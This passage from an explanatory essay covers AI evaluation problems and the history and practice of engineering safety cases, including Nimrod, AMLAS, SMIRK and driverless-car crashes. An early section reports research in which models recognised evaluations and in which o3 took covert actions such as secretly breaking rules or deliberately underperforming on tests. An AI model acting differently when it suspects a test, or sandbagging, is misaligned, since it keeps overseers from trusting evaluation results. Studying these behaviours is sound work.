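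The test itself may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI developers have often used to compare their models. Automated tests decide whether each solution works. Software developers checked the problems for OpenAI before it released the set in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

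Bad tests make a model look less capable than it is, while problems that were in its training data make it look more capable. Testing on more problems of the same kind would not correct either error.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, models classified 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from evaluations or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

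Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this later in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests, in which case the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4 percent.

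The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Making tests harder to recognise may help for a while. Running more trials or setting a stricter confidence level cannot help, because every trial shares the feature that reveals the test and changes the model's behaviour.

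Steel bends by the same amount under a given load in a test as in ordinary use, so testing a bridge poses no equivalent problem. Engineers can also test a bridge under more than its normal load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has no identifiable stress to increase.

Some products have been designed to behave differently under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software for diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and less well on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device. Investigators could look for Volkswagen's in the code, but a trained model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and no line of its code would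 contain the rule.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by fitting portable instruments to its cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to examine records of real use. Those records contain none of the signs of an artificial test, but they exist only after people have started using the model.

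## What a safety case is, and whether it works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Proofs, track tests, mileage and records of real use can each support part of that claim, but somebody still has to decide what they show together. Dangerous industries in Britain have written safety cases for about sixty years, and AI developers have recently adopted the idea for frontier models. Hardly anyone has used data to test whether safety cases prevent accidents.

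### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to that fire and dates its adoption by the British nuclear industry to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. In 1974 Parliament replaced a patchwork of detailed safety rules in other industries with broad goals. According to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, the principle was that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it.

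Safety cases came to offshore oil later. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. An official inspector had visited the platform the month before. A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990. Barrell (1992) describes the result as a commitment to make every offshore operator prepare a safety case. Railways also adopted safety cases, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

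### Prescribing a design or setting a goal

A prescriptive rule specifies part of a design or a test, as the American steamboat law of 1852 did when it required a safety valve in a locked case. A goal-setting rule sets a required result, such as keeping the risk of fire as low as is reasonably practicable, and requires the operator to argue in writing that the plant achieves it.

Inspectors can check a prescriptive rule quickly, but the people who write it cannot foresee the conditions at every plant. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes an offshore rule on firefighting water that was counter-productive, because concentrating the available water where it was needed would have worked much better. Prescriptive rules also go out of date quickly when technology changes, which is one reason goal-setting appeals to people who work on machine learning.

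The disadvantage is that inspectors have to judge an argument written by people who know the plant better than they do and want approval. The steamboat Act of 1838 gave inspectors no criteria and had no measurable effect. Goal-setting could fail in the same way unless operators have to state their own criteria in the safety case and the regulator can reject it.

### Where aviation uses them

Airliner developers mostly don't use safety cases, although a paper on safety cases for AI, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), lists aviation among the industries that do. Zotov was still proposing them for aviation in 2021. Developers of airliner software produce the evidence that DO-178C lists, and nobody has to write out why that evidence makes the aircraft safe. According to NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, an explicit argument is the main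 thing an assurance case (a broader term that also covers properties such as security) adds to standards of this kind.

Other parts of aviation do use safety cases. The British armed forces have required them for aircraft since 2002, European air traffic services write them when they change their systems, and NASA researchers have developed them for uncrewed aircraft.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brake rarely activates without cause". Evidence is something observed or measured, such as a test record. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence, or smaller claims, are enough to establish a larger claim. Context defines what the terms in a claim cover, including the operating conditions. An assumption is a claim that the case relies on but does not support.

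In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and at the consultancy Adelard turned these ideas into diagrams, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recount in *Safety Cases*. The York group developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of how people argue outside formal logic and put the main claim at the top of a tree.

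| Part | Goal Structuring Notation | Claims-Arguments-Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A "goal", in a rectangle | A "claim", in an ellipse |
| Argument | A "strategy", in a parallelogram | An "argument", in a rounded box |
| Evidence | A "solution", in a circle | "Evidence", in a rectangle |
| Context | A box with rounded ends | Usually part of the claim's wording |
| Assumption | An oval marked "A" | A claim with nothing beneath it |

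GSN and CAE differ little in logic, but GSN makes a safety case's assumptions easier to see, and CAE has fewer symbols to learn.

### A small case for the pedestrian brake

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell the pedestrian brake with a learned detector. With invented figures, its engineers might argue as follows.

- **Main claim:** The brake is acceptably safe.
- **Context:** The car is on city streets at up to 45 mph, by day or night. "Acceptably safe" means that the brake fails to stop for fewer than one in 100 pedestrians in the car's path, and brakes hard without cause less than once in 100,000 miles.
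- **Assumption:** Drivers keep watching the road.
- **Argument:** The brake can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking for nothing, so it is safe if both are rare enough and there is no other serious hazard.
- **Claim 1:** It misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100. The evidence is 300 track runs in which the car never touched the mannequin.
- **Claim 2:** It brakes hard without cause less than once in 100,000 miles. The evidence is 300,000 miles of test driving in which this never happened.
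- **Claim 3:** There is no other serious hazard. The evidence is the report of a hazard analysis.

The numbers of runs and miles are three divided by the target failure rate, which gives 95 percent confidence if the tests represent real use.

A reviewer who remembers the Tempe crash might doubt that the 300 results establish Claim 1, even if the results are accurate. All the mannequins walked with empty hands, so the tests don't show that the brake works for someone pushing a bicycle. This is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case.

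The engineers could show that the doubt is mistaken, change the brake, narrow the main claim, or accept the doubt as a small remaining risk and explain why. Suppose they test the car against a mannequin with a bicycle, and it hits the mannequin in 12 of 100 runs. The reviewer was right, so they add a radar check that brakes for any solid object in the car's path, however the detector classifies it. The car then stops in all 300 new runs. The engineers record the doubt, the failed runs and the new design in the safety case, so that later reviewers can see how they dealt with the doubt.

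The engineers now have to gather the evidence for Claim 2 again, because radar also picks up drain covers and drinks cans, and the test cars drove their 300,000 miles without the new check.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the method. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that a case should be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision, at which point they can stop.

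Every step in the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. If the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, Bloomfield and Rushby think that either the reasoning is faulty or a claim is missing. A "side-claim" gives the conditions that make a step valid. Claim 3 in the brake case serves as one, because the engineers can argue hazard by hazard only if they have found all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want it to cover combinations of hazards.

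Authors build the whole argument from five kinds of step.

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when the engineers turn "acceptably safe" into two failure rates.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as real pedestrians with mannequins.
- Calculation derives one value from others.
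- Evidence incorporation connects a test or review to the claim that it directly supports.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured" from "something useful". The engineers measured that the car stopped in 300 track runs, but they want to know whether it will stop for people in the street. To infer that, they need a theory of why track results carry over. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI evaluations lack such theories. For machine learning, the need for such a theory is probably the most useful requirement in Assurance 2.0, because engineers can easily report a detector's accuracy without explaining why it should hold elsewhere.

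They also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. Suppose a sound brake passes a daylight test 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one passes it 90 percent of the time. A pass then favours the sound brake by a factor of only 1.1, and someone who began at 50 percent confidence should move to about 52. If the figures for a night test with a bicycle are 95 and 5 percent, a pass favours the sound brake by a factor of 19 and raises confidence from 50 to 95 percent.

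Bloomfield and Rushby would like authors to build much of a safety case from standard sub-arguments that experts have already checked and standards bodies have published. Such a library would resemble the handbooks in Shaw's account of mature engineering, but it does not yet exist on any scale. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very few reports of organisations reusing each other's arguments, mainly because few people publish their experience.

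Assurance 2.0 suits machine learning poorly in one respect, because Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to understand almost completely how the system works. Engineers could still write an Assurance 2.0 safety case for a car in which a simple guard catches the detector's mistakes.

### Ten claims at 95 percent

Suppose a case depends on ten claims, all of which have to be true, and assessors are 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

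0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten claims, each held with 95 percent confidence, are not independent, confidence in all ten together depends on how the doubts overlap. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the ten doubts of 5 percent add up to 50 percent and leave only 50 percent confidence in the whole. In the best case, the claims are all true or all false together, and confidence stays at 95 percent. If the claims are independent, assessors would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in all ten.

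This problem is worse in large safety cases. If a case depends on a hundred independent claims, each held with 95 percent confidence, the joint confidence is 0.6 percent, which would be absurd for a plant that had run safely for decades.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods always give very low confidence values that hardly depend on the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one.

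One way to combine two independent kinds of evidence for the same claim is to multiply the doubts they leave. For example, if testing leaves a 5 percent doubt that a program is free of unreachable code and automated analysis leaves 10 percent, together they leave 0.5 percent. The method then multiplies the resulting 99.5 percent confidence by the confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient. If that is 90 percent, the result is about 89.5 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent for testing alone, which is odd because a second kind of supporting evidence should not reduce confidence.

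If each claim covers a separate hazard, they take a weighted average. In another example, the hazards account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the concern, and confidence in the corresponding claims is 90, 95 and 80 percent, so the average is 90.5 percent. But if all three claims have to be true, the probability cannot exceed 80 percent, the confidence in the weakest claim. The average makes more sense as the chance that the system copes with the next dangerous situation, where only one of the three hazards will arise.

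Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found examples in which each gave implausible answers. In one example, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such a case before any confidence was calculated, because assessors check the logic first and could not accept a claim they considered almost certainly false. That check would not catch a false claim that the assessors confidently believed.

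Practitioners are also doubtful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The paper uses the method anyway, arguing that its figures may help compare options even if they are unreliable as absolute probabilities. This seems about right, because if a calculation shows that one claim contributes most of the doubt, engineers know where to work next, whatever the total.

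### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry into the loss.

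The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. It missed the main dangers, including the risk of the fire that destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the case as paperwork.

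In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases in general were too long and obscurely written, that contractors produced them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and that they ended up as "shelf-ware". He called the result "paper safety". His review had proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make authors think about danger from the start, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry considered and rejected the idea.

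The Nimrod accident is good evidence that a safety case can be expensive, officially approved and wrong. It is weaker evidence against safety cases as a method, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He had the benefit of hindsight, but the danger was a physical feature of the aircraft that a careful inspection could have found.

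### Confirmation bias

Leveson argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this kind of failure. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. Engineers trying to show that the same system is unsafe will look in different places and may find more problems. On this view, better staff would not have fixed the Nimrod safety case, because they would still have been asked to defend a conclusion that everyone already believed.

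Supporters of safety cases largely accept that the danger is real. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development ends, but they consider this one credible. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. Supporters and critics disagree about whether anything can control these hazards.

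The traditional safeguard is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a guide to judging safety cases, with appendices on common problems and on the traps that the Nimrod review identified. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so having one is not enough. A reviewer also needs time, technical knowledge and no reason to please the people under review. American steamboat inspectors had such a reason when boat owners paid their fees.

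Defeaters answer Leveson's objection more directly, because they make looking for faults part of writing the safety case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also describes a way to reverse the argument. The safety case's writers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. This meets the objection fairly well in principle, but writers under pressure can choose to raise only the doubts they know they can answer.

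Scoring makes that temptation worse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A case with eight of ten resolved would score 8|10. The score does not define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. Authors could also raise it to 98|100 by adding 90 trivial defeaters and resolving them all. The 2020 manifesto *Assurance 2.0* therefore ties confidence to both the number and severity of defeaters.

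Another weakness is that a safety case can go out of date. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should begin the case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) say that engineers traditionally write a case to get a system approved and do not expect to change it often. They propose instead linking the case to measurements from operation. For the brake, the carmaker could count hard stops without cause in cars on the road. If the rate rose above one in 100,000 miles, Claim 2 would be false and the engineers would have to reopen the case.

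Such measurements also limit confirmation bias, because the people who write the safety case do not control what happens on the road. They work best for frequent, minor failures. Fleet data may show within weeks that the vehicles brake too often, whereas 30 years of successful flying only made people more confident in the Nimrod.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Zotov says that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since operators there had to write safety cases. This is consistent with safety cases working, but it compares only one industry before and after, and safety cases were only part of the reform that followed Lord Cullen's inquiry. Major accidents are also rare. If one had happened every ten years on average, a decade without any would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time, and 30 years without any about 5 percent of the time.

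Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and found the evidence for safety cases weak. They consider accounts of large projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of whether safety cases work, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Those practitioners were often positive, but their approval is weak evidence, since many of the people who approved the Nimrod safety case were presumably positive too.

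All three reviewers work on safety cases at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to play down its success. They also point out that few other safety activities have better evidence behind them. Evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share accident data, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice to compare the results with and without a safety case.

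Some argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, rather than ask whether they work at all. A safety case has some effect because it takes engineers away from other safety work. Some critics would rather spend that effort on detailed standards for each industry, which inspectors could apply in the same way to every product.

The reviewers' proposed study would follow aircraft software through five years of operation and compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would count the safety incidents caused by the software and check whether engineers came to understand its failures better. The reviewers suggest that a more rigorous argument might make almost no difference to software for an airliner's wheel brakes, which engineers already understand, but might reduce incidents in an uncrewed aircraft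 that taxis by itself. If they are right, safety cases would be most useful for new kinds of system, including learned ones, which have no established standard for what evidence to collect. They doubt that industry would pay for the study.

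## Safety cases for vehicles and other single-purpose systems

Engineers have begun writing safety cases for learned systems, although evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is still limited. Most of the public examples concern road vehicles. They range from a simulated system that brakes for pedestrians, whose developers published the full safety case, to Waymo's driverless taxis, for which the company has published an outline of the argument but much less of the evidence.

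### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case for a single learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument template with their own claims and evidence.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
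|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that engineers have given it, in its stated environment | Descriptions of the whole system, its environment and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | The detailed requirements for the model express those safety requirements correctly | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Data requirements, a log of how engineers collected the data, and checks of the result |
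| 4. Training | The type of model and its settings suit the task | A log of design decisions, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on training | Independent tests or proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component meets its requirements inside the whole system, and will go on doing so | Tests of the whole system, and a log of expected errors and how the system handles them |

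During the first two stages, engineers turn a safety need into numbers. A car might have to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. A network that draws boxes on images needs a more exact rule, such as that no box may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Engineers also have to decide which errors matter most. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, though both reduce accuracy equally.

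The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was impressive, but 93.6 percent of the patients in its training data were male. They also cite a study of eye images that three specialists labelled first by majority vote and later by resolving their disagreements. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

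AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and it assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. If those requirements omit people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, as Uber's design did, engineers could complete all six stages without noticing the omission. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. Habli and colleagues therefore place AMLAS inside a larger argument, alongside a companion method, SACE, that covers the system's hazards and its other safeguards.

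### SMIRK, a brake that exists only in simulation

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. They published the software, the data and the safety argument, and believe they were the first people other than its inventors to apply AMLAS in full.

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates when the car would hit it.
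2. If less than four seconds remain, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, another network tests whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the pedestrian passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

Step 3 checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model learned from. A network compresses the picture into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly. If the error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and leaves the driver in control. The designers added the check because they thought a driver could still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK had missed, but would have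 almost no chance of counteracting an unnecessary sudden stop.

The operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The design does not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

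All the images came from a commercial driving simulator. Borg and colleagues ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying speed, direction and distance, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. They trained the detector on three of the adult figures and a cylinder. They held out a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids for verification. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the model, ran the verification.

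| Requirement | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also located pedestrians to within 13 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and never took more than 52 milliseconds to process an image, against a limit of 100.

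The detector needed the check to meet its limit on false detections. Without it, the detector classified some pyramids as people, but the check rejected all of these detections. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the detector had found but drew inaccurate bounding boxes around, and braking for them would have been correct.

The check also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it raised the number of missed detections from 210 to 2,972. Across all distances, 92 percent of the extra misses were of the only man in the verification data, a road worker. The training data included nobody like him, so the check probably rejected him as unfamiliar, as its designers intended. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single bad image could stop it from braking for him.

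SMIRK fails one of its requirements as written. Borg and colleagues specified that in 99 percent of five-image sequences, SMIRK should miss a pedestrian no more than once, which allows 1 percent to contain two or more misses. They measured 2.3 percent but applied a limit of 3 percent, and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. They may have intended the 3 percent limit. Readers can find the discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case.

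They then tested the complete braking system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects, and repeated each with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the road worker, and never braked for an object. In the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit two people who had started 15 to 20 metres away, one of them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. These runs count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to avoid the collision.

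### Would the argument hold on a real road?

The top claim is that the learned component meets its safety requirements within the operating conditions. In simulation, the evidence mostly supports this claim, except for the disputed requirement. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of driving, 50 successful runs would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that SMIRK fails to brake for fewer than about 6 percent of pedestrians.

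The evidence does not support the claim on a real country road, even in perfect weather. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they describe several of the gaps in the evidence. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the detector has been exposed to almost nothing that it might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every other object has the signature of a simple sphere. The detector also performs worse when a person is partly out of view. The out-of-distribution check is unreliable within 10 metres, so the designers switched it off at that range.

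The verification data contain more than 200,000 images but only three human figures. They are good evidence of how SMIRK handles those figures at many angles and distances, but weak evidence of how it would handle other people, especially since one of the three caused so many extra misses. Borg had also found in earlier work that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two different simulators.

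In Assurance 2.0 terms, moving from simulated people to real ones is a substitution, and SMIRK's safety case has no theory to justify the substitution. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most. Those stages would probably also cost the most.

The safety case was large, with 34 items of evidence, even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road. The companies involved were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, so the researchers removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Companies that sell braking systems have more to lose, which helps explain why so few complete safety cases are public.

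### Four standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It does not cover a detector that has no fault but still fails to recognise a road worker. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

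Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or unusual clothing, and change the design if the risk is too high. They then verify that the system handles the list of known dangerous scenarios, and run further tests to discover others, which they add to the list. The process ends when they judge that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare enough, which is the hardest judgement to support with tests.

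ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the AI inside the vehicle. It covers most of the same topics as AMLAS, including a model's safety requirements, the data, and the argument that the model is safe enough.

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first issued in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the case must address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of passengers, and requires independent assessment. Companies must also choose measurements that would show after release if one of their claims was false. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design or set a level of acceptable risk, so each company must decide how safe its vehicle should be and defend that choice.

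### Waymo's criterion

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top claim of the safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the vehicle standards. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. The definition relies on judgement and sets no numerical limit, so Waymo has to break the claim down into criteria it can check.

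Waymo groups hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers hardware and software, including their faults. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives, and the operational layer covers how the service is run, such as how staff respond to a stranded car. The company assesses the remaining risk before it releases new software, which partly answers the objection that a retrained system is a new system.

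Using several criteria also prevents a good average from hiding a bad result. Suppose a fleet had half as many crashes as human drivers but hit wheelchair users twice as often. Most people would probably call the risk to wheelchair users unreasonable, despite the lower overall crash rate.

The weakness is that Waymo decides when the criterion is met, and it has published the structure of its argument without most of the evidence. Outsiders can check its low crash rates against public crash reports, but they cannot look for defeaters in the full argument because they have not seen it.

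### What the law will require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continuous monitoring on the road. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), they must also provide "structured evidence" that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. This is in substance a safety case, and Waymo also uses the absence of unreasonable risk as its criterion.

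AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted on identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could get approval in one and sell in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement. WAM reported that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but a UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. The rules do not apply to systems that only assist a driver, so they would not cover a pedestrian braking system like SMIRK.

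Much of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was not yet in force at the start of 2026. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, a vehicle passes the Act's central test if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The test does not require a safety case, although the detailed regulations still to come could require one.

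The government will judge whether a vehicle drives "safely" against a statement of safety principles, and it consulted on a draft from June to September 2026. Self-driving vehicles would have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than that of the average driver. The draft has ten principles about behaviour, such as adapting to the weather, and no numerical targets. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK supports that choice but wants more guidance on how officials will apply the principles. Parliament still has to approve the final version.

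Without numerical targets, someone will have to explain how a company's crash figures and test results relate to the "careful and competent" standard, and a safety case is the obvious place to do it.

### Two crashes

A safety case could have exposed how much Uber relied on the human operator before the Tempe crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Engineers writing a safety case would have had to state the claim that the remaining operator would intervene in time, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence. Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when engineers count on a person as a safeguard. By asking for that evidence, the reviewer could also have uncovered the one-second delay before braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's brake, since both left more to the operator.

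A hazard analysis should also have included people crossing the road outside crosswalks, because many do. But federal investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan at the time of the 2018 crash. A company without one might have written a poor safety case or ignored a good one. Uber published an outline for a safety case in 2019.

The other crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

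Few people would have predicted that exact sequence, but a reviewer could have found the problem without doing so. Pulling over was the car's intended safe response to a minor collision, so a safety case would have needed a claim that moving after a collision is safe. "Someone may be under the car" is a fairly obvious defeater, because human drivers have dragged people too. Crash statistics would have been much less likely to reveal the problem because the situation is so rare.

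Uber's delay before braking and Cruise's manoeuvre to clear the road were both precautions, and each contributed to the harm in its crash. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check could also contribute to harm. Engineers tend to list such features as evidence of safety, but each one needs its own hazard analysis.

A safety case would have done less to address Cruise's conduct after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said it had misrepresented safety information. Regulators can rely on a safety case only if they trust the company that supplies the evidence.

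### Why a single task helps

Each of these systems has one job, which keeps the list of hazards short. SMIRK's designers found only two kinds of hazard and could write requirements for both. Stated operating conditions also limit the evidence a system needs. For example, a car needs no data about snow if something prevents it from driving in snow. The harms are also familiar, and police and insurers have counted them for decades.

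Human drivers are a baseline for judging what is acceptable, but the comparison is useful only if it is fair. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* notes that the British draft requires data about human drivers to come from comparable places and circumstances and to be sufficiently representative of Great Britain. Waymo, which began trials in London in 2026, would not meet that condition with its American record alone.

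Medicine offers some of the same advantages. Hawkins and colleagues discuss software that screens X-ray images for cancer. Engineers can set limits on missed cancers and false alarms based on how well human experts do, and can relax them somewhat if a doctor checks each result independently. But operating conditions in a hospital are harder to hold constant than those of a country road in a simulator. Models that predict which intensive-care patients with COVID-19 will die are very sensitive to hospitals' admission decisions, which depend on how many beds are free. A busy week could therefore take such a model outside the conditions in its safety case, even if the software hasn't changed.

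## Safety cases for general-purpose models

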